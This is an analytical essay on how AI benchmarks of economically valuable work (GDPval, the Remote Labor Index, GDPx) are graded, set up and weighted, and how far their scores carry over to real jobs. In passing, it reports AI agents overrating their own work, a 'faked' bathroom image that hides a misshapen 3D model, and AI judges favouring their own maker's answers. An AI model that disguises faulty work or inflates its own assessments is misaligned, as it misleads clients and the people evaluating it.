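To measure agreement between GDPval's graders, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They defined two graders' agreement on a deliverable as one minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. Average agreement was 70.8 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected if each grader chose the winner by tossing a coin.

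Disagreement on this scale pulls a measured win rate towards 50 per cent. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.708, which gives *e* ≈ 0.18

If the AI should win a share *w* of the comparisons, its measured win rate is *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*w*, or roughly 0.18 + 0.64*w*. A model that should win every time would score only 82 per cent. Random disagreement makes the score too high for a model that is behind the experts and too low for one that is ahead. On these assumptions, GPT-5.2's 70.9 per cent would correspond to a true win rate of about 82 per cent, and GDPval scores could level off in the low eighties even if the models kept improving.

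Adding graders doesn't solve this problem if the score is an average of their separate verdicts, as it is on GDPval. A majority vote of three graders, which the Remote Labor Index uses, would cut the error rate from 18 per cent to about 8 per cent.

The calculation is too pessimistic for weak models. GPT-4o scored 12.5 per cent, which is below the formula's minimum, the score for a model that should never win. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agree more about weaker models, whose work is easier to tell apart from an expert's. Some of the disagreement is also probably a matter of taste. Two clients may want different things from the same price quote, in which case there is no single right answer.

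Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement between evaluators on the Remote Labor Index, which was 94.4 per cent at launch, to fall as AI work gets better. They suggest countering this with more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations. A new agreement rate would be more informative than the launch one, because two evaluators who passed work at random at Fable 5.2's pass rate of 41.3 per cent would agree only 52 per cent of the time.

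### Judging like a client

A paying client cares whether the work is usable, but a grader with no money at stake might judge it by how it looks. Brand and Burnham could not find out much about how the two suites guard against this. Mazeika and colleagues do describe using videos and documents to train evaluators to take a client's point of view. They also warned evaluators about faults that a client would mind, such as unreadable text in an image, or a pixel image when the brief asked for vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size.

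The time graders spend may matter more than their instructions. GDPval graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they assessed a task, over a quarter of the time a professional takes to do it. Graders on the Remote Labor Index spent less than 1 per cent of the time a professional takes. In a few minutes, a grader can reject an empty file but may not notice that one wall on a floor plan is in the wrong place. As AI systems make fewer obvious errors, short evaluations will tend to make scores too high.

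Appearance affects scores on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 by almost nine points, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Patwardhan and colleagues also raised GPT-5's win rate by five points with a prompt that was mostly about formatting. The model had to convert every page to an image and check for text that was cut off or hard to read. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares, and the new prompt eliminated them.

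The graders had reason to penalise black squares, since a client would object to them too. But a well-presented spreadsheet with a wrong total is worse for a client than an ugly one with the right total. A grader who misses the mistake will prefer the well-presented one, which favours models that are good at presentation.

### The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index

Human evaluation gets more expensive as the deliverables improve, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to see whether it could replace the human evaluators. The judge is an agent that opens the professional's deliverable and the AI's in real applications, inspects them, and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work.

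The Center tuned the judge on work by four older models: Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3 per cent of that work, so the Center chose one pass threshold for all four models, set so that the judge accepted about the same share. It then used that threshold on two newer models.

| Models | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the AI judge | Accepted by the judge but not by humans |
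|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43) | At least 28 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20) | 18.8% (45) | At least 25 |

The last column is the difference between the two counts. It is the minimum number of pieces of work that the judge passed and humans rejected, because the judge may also have rejected some work that humans accepted. If the human verdicts are right, more than half of the judge's passes were wrong for each model. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

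The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The Center concludes that an AI judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people for measuring how much work AI can do. Even the relative scores are unreliable for models that perform similarly. Humans accepted five more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted only two more.

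An AI judge is likely to miss the kind of fault that an AI worker is likely to make. The faked bathroom picture, for example, looks good, and an agent that is bad at using 3D software is unlikely to find the misshapen model behind it.

This also explains why a threshold that worked for the older models was too lenient for the newer ones. When bad work looks bad, a judge can reject it on appearance alone. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 produced work that looked better but could still have serious hidden faults, so more of it passed. Matching the overall human acceptance rate was also a weak test of the judge, because a judge can accept 3 per cent of deliverables and still choose the wrong ones.

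The newer models' setup may have added to the problem. An AI critic reviewed each deliverable and sent it back for changes until it found nothing more to fix or the budget ran out. If AI critics and AI judges overlook similar faults, the deliverables had already gone through a check much like the judge's.

### Are other automated judges more reliable?

Patwardhan and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 65.7 per cent of the time, about five points less than the experts agreed with each other. That agreement rate doesn't rule out a large bias in the scores. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index may have agreed with humans on as many as 215 of Opus 4.8's 240 projects, or 90 per cent, yet it more than doubled the model's score.

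The GDPval grader runs on GPT-5, and it agrees with experts less when it assesses OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers, which would make OpenAI's scores too high. They exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks from automated grading because the grader has no internet access, can run only Python code and has trouble with sounds other than speech. They still recommend using human experts as graders.

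Studies of other kinds of work also found AI judges too generous, though less so. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automated judge scored answers to business questions 6.4 percentage points higher than human graders did. But when shown the judge's scores, the human graders rated 96 per cent of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, so asking experts whether a score looks reasonable may not reveal the leniency. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge's ratings averaged 0.33 points above human ratings for work done with GPT models and 0.15 above for work done with Claude. The difference between these two gaps could be chance (*p* = 0.07).

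The best evidence for automatic scoring comes from investment banking. *BankerToolBench* (2026) collected 172 ratings from 21 bankers of work by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Deliverables with a rubric score above 0.8 were 3.35 times as likely as the others to be acceptable to a banker. Deliverables that one banker found acceptable were 3.68 times as likely as the others to be acceptable to a second banker. So a good rubric can identify usable work about as well as a colleague can. But the cut-off of 0.8 suits those two models, and it might be too lenient for later ones, as the Center's threshold was.

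The pass mark can change a score a lot even if every individual verdict is right. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of building web pages, has a list of criteria for each problem. Raising the share of criteria a page had to meet from 75 to 90 per cent lowered the average pass rate for the same pages from 58.2 to 44.9 per cent.

An AI judge is more trustworthy when it doesn't have to operate any software. Brand and Burnham consider an AI judge reasonable for APEX-Agents, where the rubrics list separate facts to check and about 90 per cent of the tasks end in a text answer. Agents' Last Exam mostly avoids AI judges by using scripts and hidden reference answers. One legal task, described in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, is to calculate fees from a billing register, and a script checks the total. A script won't give extra credit for an attractive layout, but it may reject a sound answer that its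 author didn't foresee, making the score too low.

### From one hour to 24

The Remote Labor Index's setup changed almost completely between its launch and July 2026, according to Mazeika and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety.

| | Launch, October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per project | 1 hour by default | Up to 24 hours |
| Scaffold | OpenHands, Scale AI's own, or an integrated agent such as Manus | Claude Code or Codex CLI, with screen control added |
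| Software | A command line with image, speech and video generators, or a desktop with few relevant programs | A Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, never above $30 | Limit of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Independent review | None | An AI critic that asks for revisions |

The launch setup probably made the scores too low. The one-hour limit was short even for an AI, because rendering a long animation takes time on any computer. The command-line scaffold also strongly encouraged models to make videos with Google's Veo, and Brand and Burnham point out that the videos had Veo's weaknesses, such as inaccurate text. A model that could have written an animation program itself might have done better without this instruction.

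By July, agents could use Blender for 3D models, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. They also got a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The Center added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief. The worker then makes changes.

Fable 5's higher spending limit would have given it an advantage only on projects where the other models ran out of money and Fable 5, which costs more to run, did not.

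#### What would older models score now?

The launch scores were too low, so the rise since then looks too steep. The better setup doesn't by itself make the July scores too high. The Center says the new setup is close to how people actually use the models, and it aims to show what the models can realistically accomplish. Better scaffolds are also real progress, and a client who hires an AI agent benefits from them. But some of the gain can happen only once. If 24 hours is enough for nearly every project, allowing 48 won't help much.

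It's hard to tell how large the effect was. The index's makers told Brand and Burnham that they had added software and extended the time limit considerably before they tested Opus 4.5, which scored only about 4 per cent. This suggests that those changes alone did not help much, at least with that model.

On another test, the same model scored much higher with a different scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a test in which agents try to reproduce scientific results. Its makers had published a score for Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold. Within about a week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini showed them that the model did far better in Claude Code, especially after they fixed a few grading errors. They then declared the test solved. Reproducing results involves a lot of coding, which Claude Code was made for, so the gain from switching scaffolds could be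 much smaller on animation or architecture.

Rerunning old models with the July setup would help show how much the setup changes the score. Sonnet 4.5 completed five projects at launch, and Fable 5 completed 38 in July, a difference of 33. If Sonnet 4.5 completed 15 projects with the July setup, 10 of the 33 would be due to the setup and 23 to the better model. If it still completed only five, the setup might still have helped Fable 5, because an old model may be unable to use Blender well or act on a critic's comments. At launch, GPT-5 completed four projects with a command line but only two when it could control a desktop.

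For this reason, the researchers should also run Fable 5 with the old one-hour setup. The Center's July results include only three new models, all run on the new setup, so the effect of the models can't be separated from the effect of the setup. The later rise from Fable 5's 38 projects to Fable 5.2's 99 is better evidence of progress in the models, provided the setup has stayed the same since July.

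#### Setup effects on other suites

GDPval scores also depend on the setup. GPT-5 and o3 scored higher when Patwardhan and colleagues let them reason for longer. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 used 30 to 60 per cent more tokens than Opus 4.5 on its version of the test, and looked at images of its own work more often. Opus 4.6's higher rating may therefore come partly from doing more work on each task, and comparing scores alone leaves out the cost of that extra work.

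Brand and Burnham suspect that APEX-Agents scores are too low because the test's scaffold has 79 tools, many of which are only wrappers around well-known Python programs that the models could probably use better directly. Tamindir reports that GDPx avoids this problem by running each model in its maker's own software where possible, such as Claude Code for Opus 5.5 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra. But a difference between two companies' scores may then come from the software rather than the models.

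### Finding past answers

Agents with web access might find the answers instead of doing the work, which would make scores too high. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 projects private and checked that none of the project descriptions can be found by searching. Some of the professionals' deliverables are online, though not as complete downloadable files, and the researchers block those sites. Brand and Burnham warn that archives and other sites may hold copies. But only 33 of the projects that Mazeika and colleagues collected were examples of work found online. Copying all of them would add at most 14 points, so it can't account for a score of 41.3 per cent.

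More than half of GDPval's public tasks involve web research, and Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 per cent are now easier than intended because time has passed. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still to come, but a model can now look up what happened. The easier tasks could raise a score by up to five points, while two others that depend on web pages that no longer work could lower it by up to one.

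Anyone can also train a model on GDPval's 220 public tasks, which have been online since September 2025. LLM Stats' *GDPval-Rubrics Leaderboard* describes a version that scores them with public rubrics, and a developer could use those rubrics to train a model to meet each requirement. The scores themselves give no evidence that anyone has done this, but a high score on the public tasks is less convincing than the same score on private ones. Agents' Last Exam uses held-out private tasks for its official leaderboard and plans to replace its public set about every six months.

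### Training for the test

A developer can also train on new tasks that resemble those in a test without ever seeing the test. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains to more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens whatever worked. This training needs many tasks that can be graded. One possible source is GDPval+, the data company Snorkel AI's collection of original tasks by professionals, created in the spirit of GDPval. According to Snorkel AI's *GDPval measuring AI on economically valuable real world work*, GDPval+ also adds longer tasks and work that goes through several drafts.

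If training on such tasks teaches a model to write better price quotes, its higher score is accurate and its users benefit. But the gain may not carry over to other kinds of work, as with GDPval's jump in late 2025, so targeted training tends to make forecasts of general automation too early. Testing models on a new kind of task would help detect this, because a model with general ability should do well from the start.

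### Who gains from a high or low score

OpenAI sells the models that GDPval tests and benefits when they score well. Companies that sell training data may benefit from low scores, which suggest that AI developers need more data. These companies include Scale AI, whose staff run the human evaluations for the Remote Labor Index, and the 14 suppliers behind GDPx. These interests don't prove that any score is wrong.

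SemiAnalysis accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks the first time, according to Under30CEO. This is its answer to the suspicion that suppliers simply wrote tasks for AI to fail. Kan and colleagues argue that it takes expertise to write a task that current models solve less than a fifth of the time and that is hard for the right reasons. They say many popular tests use unfair tasks instead. SemiAnalysis's screening found faults in nearly half of the tasks in one popular coding benchmark. Such faults usually make scores too low, because even a perfect answer can fail.

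Independent reruns would be the best protection against bias from a test's maker, but they are hardest to do when most tasks are kept private to prevent leaks. Artificial Analysis could build its own version of GDPval because 220 tasks are public. The Remote Labor Index has only ten public projects, and although its evaluation software is open, developers who want an official score must ask Scale AI to judge the work.

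## How much of the economy do the tasks represent?

Even an accurate score describes only the tasks in the test. People in the 44 occupations that GDPval covers earn about 29 per cent of US wages, but they spend much of their time on work that GDPval doesn't test. Tasks like GDPval's probably account for between 6 and 14 per cent of US wages, though part of that estimate is a guess. The share is harder to estimate for the Remote Labor Index and GDPx, because their makers chose the work in other ways and no wage statistics match it.

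### How OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each produced more than 5 per cent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. These ranged from real estate, at 13.8 per cent, to information, at 5.4 per cent, and together produced about 76 per cent of GDP. Construction, transport and farming were each below the threshold.

The researchers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it. They then took from each sector the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that passed the 60 per cent digital threshold (retail has only four).

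GDPval gives each sector the same number of places, regardless of how much its occupations earn. Real estate is the largest sector by GDP, but its five occupations earn only $62 billion a year, about 2 per cent of the wages in all 44 occupations. Concierges, one of the five, earn $1.8 billion in total. In professional services, the fifth and last place went to project management specialists, who earn $109 billion. The sixth-ranked occupation in that sector was left out, even if it earns many times more than concierges.

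The digital threshold is also generous. Registered nurses met it, although much of their work is physical care. OpenAI's weights for O\*NET tasks don't measure time, so updating a patient's record can count as much as bedside care that takes much longer.

Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation and matched them to O\*NET's descriptions of the job. The 220 public tasks cover 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or 14 per cent. (The 1,470 are presumably the tasks listed for the 44 occupations, since O\*NET has more than 18,000 in total.) Experts also rated how representative each task in the full set was, giving an average of 4.43 out of 5. But a set of representative tasks can still miss most of what a job involves.

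### How 64 kinds of freelance work became 23

Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories and dropped those whose projects usually require physical work, a team, conversations with the client or access to the client's live systems. They also dropped work whose quality can't be judged immediately. These rules removed coaching, recruitment, project management, customer service and photography, among others. They excluded most legal categories because the files contain personal information. The paper gives the number of remaining categories as 43 in one place and 45 in another.

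The researchers advertised for freelancers in the remaining categories and collected 550 past projects. They removed projects that needed human contact, came in formats their web viewer could not display, or were unsuitable for other reasons. The final 240 projects cover 23 categories, none of them from Upwork's groups for customer service, IT and networking, sales and marketing, or writing. Bookkeeping is also missing, although it was eligible.

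Leaving out content writing lowers the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues excluded it because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would have provided little information. If writing made up 10 per cent of freelance work and AI could complete 80 per cent of that writing, adding it back would raise Fable 5.2's rate from 41.3 to about 45 per cent. Adding back the work that requires talking to clients would probably lower the rate.

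To check how typical the projects were, the researchers looked at 275 jobs by 60 randomly chosen Upwork freelancers and found about the same average completion time as in the index. Their comparison of types of work is weaker. They classified the names of Upwork's categories and counted each category once, which made software, research and writing look like a small part of freelancing. They acknowledge that the jobs clients post lean more towards software. Design and video therefore make up a larger share of the index than of the work people buy on Upwork. Brand and Burnham attribute this to the requirement that evaluators be able to judge the output by looking or listening.

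### The case against GDP weights

Kan and colleagues, who made GDPx, think it is a mistake to build a general benchmark around GDP shares or O\*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a limited number of sectors where the most advanced AI earns a high return, and they think anyone tracking the best models should test them there. Their 11 fields are chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, software engineering, cybersecurity, finance, quantitative trading, law, alignment and recursive self-improvement (using AI to develop better AI). They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. Government and real estate together produce a quarter of US GDP and supply ten of GDPval's 44 occupations.

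Choosing fields by their expected AI revenue is a sensible way to help a chip designer choose a model. It is much less useful for estimating how much human work AI could take over, because AI revenue and employment can differ widely. A trading firm with 200 staff might spend more on AI than an insurer with 20,000. If the revenue forecast is wrong, GDPx will also track the wrong fields for its own purpose. Its top score of 12 per cent is not an estimate of the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

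### What share of US wages GDPval covers

The coverage of GDPval is the product of two factors:

share of all wages = (wages in the 44 occupations ÷ all wages) × (share of those workers' time spent on tasks like GDPval's)

The first factor comes from official statistics. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, who used data for May 2024. The US had 154.2 million jobs that month, according to salarybyoccupation.pages.dev, a site that republishes government data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the mean annual wage at $67,920. Multiplying the two gives total annual wages of about $10.5 trillion.

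| Quantity | Value | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Wages in the 44 occupations | $3.0 trillion | Measured |
| All US wages | $10.5 trillion | Measured |
| The 44 occupations' share of wages | 29% | Measured |
| Share of time spent on tasks like GDPval's | 20–50% | Guessed |
| Share of all wages that such tasks account for | 6–14% | Partly guessed |

By May 2025, total US wages had grown to about $10.8 trillion, across 155.5 million jobs with a mean wage of $69,770, according to Wagedex's *Average Salary in the U.S.* If total wages in the 44 occupations grew at the same rate, their share is still 29 per cent. These statistics leave out the self-employed, so they don't cover most of the freelancers whose work is in the Remote Labor Index.

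The analysts, consultants and lawyers surveyed for APEX-Agents spent 47 per cent of their time on core activities, which is close to the upper end of the guess. Those are desk jobs, and nurses, police supervisors and recreation workers probably spend much less time on work that ends in a document, which is why the guess extends lower. A time-use survey of the 44 occupations could replace the guess with a measurement.

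The range of 6 to 14 per cent could also understate how widely the scores apply. People in hundreds of other occupations write reports and fill in spreadsheets, and a model that does well on GDPval would probably do well on some of that work. The amount of similar work depends heavily on how "similar" is defined. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* and two other studies used AI models to sort O\*NET's tasks and got very different results.

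| Study | Which tasks count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Future of Work with AI Agents* | Computer tasks done more than monthly, in occupations that mainly use computers | 2,131 (11%) |
| *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* | Tasks that involve computer use | 5,806 (about 31%) |
| *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* | Tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time | 11,768 (63%) |

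*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) uses the strictest test, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) uses the loosest. A claim that AI can do "most tasks" could therefore mean most of a tenth of the list or most of two thirds of it. All these percentages count tasks without weighting them by time, so a duty that takes five minutes a week counts as much as one that takes most of the day.

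### The same results with different weights

GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks, so a concierge's task counts as much as a general manager's. The total earnings of general and operations managers, however, are 265 times those of concierges.

Weighting the occupations differently can change the headline rate even if every individual result stays the same. The example below uses three of GDPval's occupations with invented scores. The wage weights are OpenAI's figures for each occupation's total wages. The hours weights are rough worker counts, used on the assumption that everyone works the same hours. Each count is the occupation's total wages divided by its average pay in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*.

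| Occupation | Invented score | Equal weight | Wage weight | Hours weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | 40% | 33.3% | 51.6% | 37.7% |
| Registered nurses | 60% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 90% | 33.3% | 13.4% | 28.3% |
| **Headline rate** | | **63%** | **54%** | **61%** |

The wage-weighted rate is the lowest because the AI does worst at the best-paid job. Swapping the scores for managers and customer service representatives would leave the equal-weight rate at 63 per cent, but would raise the wage-weighted rate to 73 per cent and the hours-weighted rate to 66 per cent.

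Weighting occupations by wages is the right choice for estimating how much of the national payroll is exposed to AI, and weighting them by hours is better for estimating how much of people's working time AI could take over. Equal weights measure how well AI does in an occupation picked at random from OpenAI's list, which few people would want to know. But they are simple, and with only five public tasks per occupation, weighting some occupations heavily would make the score less stable. Under wage weights, the five public tasks for general and operations managers would make up 16 per cent of the score.

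### Mapping tests onto occupations

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* uses GPT-5 to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET's job families and work activities, which gives a way to compare suites. In a check of 90 matches, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90 per cent of the time. The table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Suite | Tasks examined | Job families covered (of 23) | Work activities covered (of 41) |
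|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| SWE-Lancer | 198 | 2 | 5 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 10,288 | 13 | 35 |

No other benchmark covers more than GDPval. The measured coverage of the Remote Labor Index is almost certainly too low, because *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* includes only nine of the index's public examples. SWE-Lancer's coverage is narrow, as one would expect when all its jobs came from one client.

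A single matching task is enough for a job family to count as covered, so these figures measure how many job families a suite covers, not how evenly its tasks are spread among them. Most tasks in the 43 benchmarks belong to computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6 per cent of US workers. The study classes 88 per cent of management work as digital, but only 1.4 per cent of the benchmark tasks involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70 per cent and 0.3 per cent. The benchmarks also contain very little of what O\*NET calls interacting with others. The researchers suspect that benchmark makers prefer work with clear instructions and results that are easy to check.

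A benchmark can also be counted as covering a work activity while testing very little of it. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matches 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and finds at least one for 24 of them, but none for the other 17, which are physical or managerial. The 21 benchmarks listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include a French version of the MMLU exam, which a model could answer perfectly without helping anyone. Only two benchmarks cover "Developing Objectives and Strategies", and one of those is a bar exam.

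Mazeika and colleagues have a similar objection to using O\*NET for freelance work. Even O\*NET's most detailed activities include some as general as "Retrieve information from electronic sources", which could describe part of nearly any Upwork project.

High scores for an occupation can come from a small part of the job. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, AI scored 0.88 on the 114 items relevant to economists, but those items covered two of the ten work activities the study lists as relevant to the job. For purchasing coordinators, AI scored 0.83 on 117 items that covered one of ten activities. Adding questions about the same activities would make the scores more precise but no more representative of the whole job.

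### Six thousand tasks rated by workers

Mertens and colleagues, at MIT FutureTech, tested far more kinds of work than GDPval does, but made each task much simpler. They had GPT-5 turn the 11,768 O\*NET tasks that passed their 10 per cent test into scenarios of about 150 words. Each scenario had to contain all the necessary information and require only a text reply. Then 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

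The raters were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each first confirmed that the scenario was realistic and typical, then rated five answers from 1 to 9 according to what a manager would think of them. The raters did not know that AI had written the answers. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The researchers discarded and replaced 43 per cent of the data they first collected because of quality checks.

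By July 2026, there were 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. Sixty per cent of the models' answers were usable without edits, 49.7 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better. These averages include small and old models, so the best models did better.

The results by job family show what the study can and can't measure.

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average human time |
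|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The study kept only the parts of repair work that a model can do in text, such as planning a job or writing it up, so AI's score of 69 per cent doesn't cover the repairs themselves. AI could therefore score highly for construction while doing almost none of the work on a building site.

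The workers' time estimates are also hard to reconcile with the length of the answers. Workers estimated that the scenarios would take 10.6 hours on average, yet the models answered in 700 words or fewer. Some short conclusions do require days of work, but many workers may have been estimating the time for the whole task as it occurs in their job, including phone calls and missing documents, rather than the simpler version in the survey. If so, the study overstates how well AI does on long tasks. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios of this kind leave out editing files, using software and repeated exchanges with other people.

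Weighting makes little difference here, because the job families' scores are fairly close together. Giving each of the 22 families the same weight raises the share of usable answers only from 60 to 62 per cent.

Multiplying 60 per cent by the 63 per cent of O\*NET tasks that passed the screen suggests that these models could write something usable for roughly 38 per cent of all listed tasks, if the unrated tasks are like the rated ones. This is much higher than the 6 to 14 per cent of wages for GDPval, but it is a share of tasks, however little time they take, and it includes tasks for which a page of text is only part of the work.

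### What the suites leave out

Physical work is the biggest omission. Construction and extraction alone have 6.4 million jobs, or 4.1 per cent of US employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Occupations that GDPval does include, such as nursing, also involve a lot of physical work.

GDPval also leaves out managing people, although 12 of its 44 occupations are managers or first-line supervisors, who earn about 41 per cent of the wages across those 44 occupations. OpenAI excluded tasks that need communication between people, so GDPval can include writing a sales manager's forecast but not running a meeting or dealing with a failing employee. Another 7 per cent of the wages go to sales representatives, estate agents and others whose main job is to persuade customers.

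In professional work, somebody is also accountable for the result. A pharmacist or lawyer may have to answer for a mistake that surfaces a year later. In these suites, the task ends when the judge gives a verdict, and an error the judge overlooks has no further consequences.

Long projects are rare in these tests. The longest GDPval task took 605 hours, but three quarters of the full set took eight hours or less. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects but excludes open-ended contracts, in which a freelancer might maintain the same website for years.

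Most of the evidence is also about the United States. OpenAI used US GDP and US wages to choose its occupations, O\*NET describes US jobs, and Mertens and colleagues accepted only raters who live in the US. A country with more farming and fewer office jobs would need a different list of occupations. The Remote Labor Index may be an exception. Its freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork for 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. The US average is $33.54 an hour, so many of them probably live in countries with lower wages.

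### Are the tasks easier or harder than average work?

The tasks are easier for AI than the full range of work that people do. A language model can't lay bricks or lift a patient, so scores would fall sharply if a test included physical work in proportion to its share of working hours.

The comparison with ordinary computer work is less clear, because test makers also remove easy tasks. GDPval discourages five-minute tasks, but a customer service representative may handle dozens of them a day. Models do best on short tasks, so they could succeed more often on all of that worker's computer tasks than on GDPval. On the other hand, the worker has to find the customer's records and ask what went wrong, while GDPval's prompts supply that kind of information.

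Tasks in the Remote Labor Index are probably harder for AI than the average Upwork job that one person can do alone from a written brief. The index leaves out writing and has a smaller share of software work than the real market, and AI is especially good at both. GDPx is harder still, because its makers wanted tasks that the best models usually fail. AI could therefore score low on both suites and still be doing a large share of easier computer work already.

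A model's performance on the rest of a job is hard to infer from a high GDPval score. The model might do even better on the short, routine requests that OpenAI filtered out and much worse on the conversations it left out. The net effect depends on how much of the working day each takes up, and the coverage estimate relies on a guess about that.

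## If AI can do the tasks, can it do the jobs?

A perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI could fill a job, but could mean a firm needs far fewer people. How many fewer depends largely on how long it takes to check the AI's work and how much the tasks AI can't do delay the rest.

### Delegating and checking

Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that AI with full scores on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents would change how people work without replacing them. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, handing work to AI and checking the results.

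Their main reason is that an agent in these suites gets one request and returns one set of files, without the questions and feedback of ordinary work. The tasks also leave out a company's policies and strategy. In GDPval's price-quote task, for example, a real sales manager might know that the client pays late and decide not to send a quote, but an AI that wrote perfect quotes would have no part in that decision.

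This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of full automation. It gives less reason to expect that people will keep the remaining work, because the lack of a test for planning doesn't show that agents plan badly.

### Could agents do the planning and checking too?

Delegating and checking are also tasks, and an agent can attempt them. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. The AI screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps about local park and water projects before bidding opens. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues and drew up a marketing plan and prices.

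Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this in a semester. But he stopped the experiment before the business opened, so it is evidence about planning a business, not running one. He suspects a few hours of human work a week would fill the gaps.

Mollick also had Fable 5.2 build a website about a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The AI had some agents criticise every word and others check claims against the sources, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was dull and the second was a children's game, and the AI detected neither problem. Once he complained, it fixed each one in minutes. Mollick's role was close to the one Brand and Burnham predict, but he estimates that the project would have taken people months. These are demonstrations by one user, so they don't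 show how often such projects succeed.

Firms can also reorganise work so that AI's weaknesses matter less. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps. A person can do each step, with or without AI's help, or AI can do it as part of an unbroken chain of such steps. They show that the cheapest chain may include steps that people do better.

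Suppose a report takes three steps, and AI is good at the first and third while a person is better at the second. The person would have to read the AI's work on the first step, do the second and write instructions for the third. If that takes an hour, and leaving all three steps to AI adds only 20 minutes of corrections, the firm saves time by using AI for the second step too, even though the person does it better. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

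AI could therefore take over most of a job before it beats people at every part of it. Firms could also split up a job, or combine the remaining tasks of several jobs into a new one. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that ignoring this redesign can bias estimates of AI's effect on workers in either direction.

### What checking costs

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time an expert would save by trying AI first on GDPval's public tasks. Suppose a task takes a person *H* minutes, reviewing the AI's version takes *R* minutes, and the AI's version is usable with probability *w*. If it isn't, the person does the whole task by hand. Ignoring the AI's running time, which was under five minutes for GPT-5:

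expected time = *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109.

| *w* | Calculation | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 109 + 0.6 × 404 | 351 minutes | 13% |
| 0.8 | 109 + 0.2 × 404 | 190 minutes | 53% |

Trying the AI first saves time only if *w* exceeds *R*/*H*, which is 27 per cent here. Even if every deliverable were usable, the person would still spend 109 minutes checking each one, and would work 3.7 times as fast as before. Any greater speedup would require checking the work faster or not checking it.

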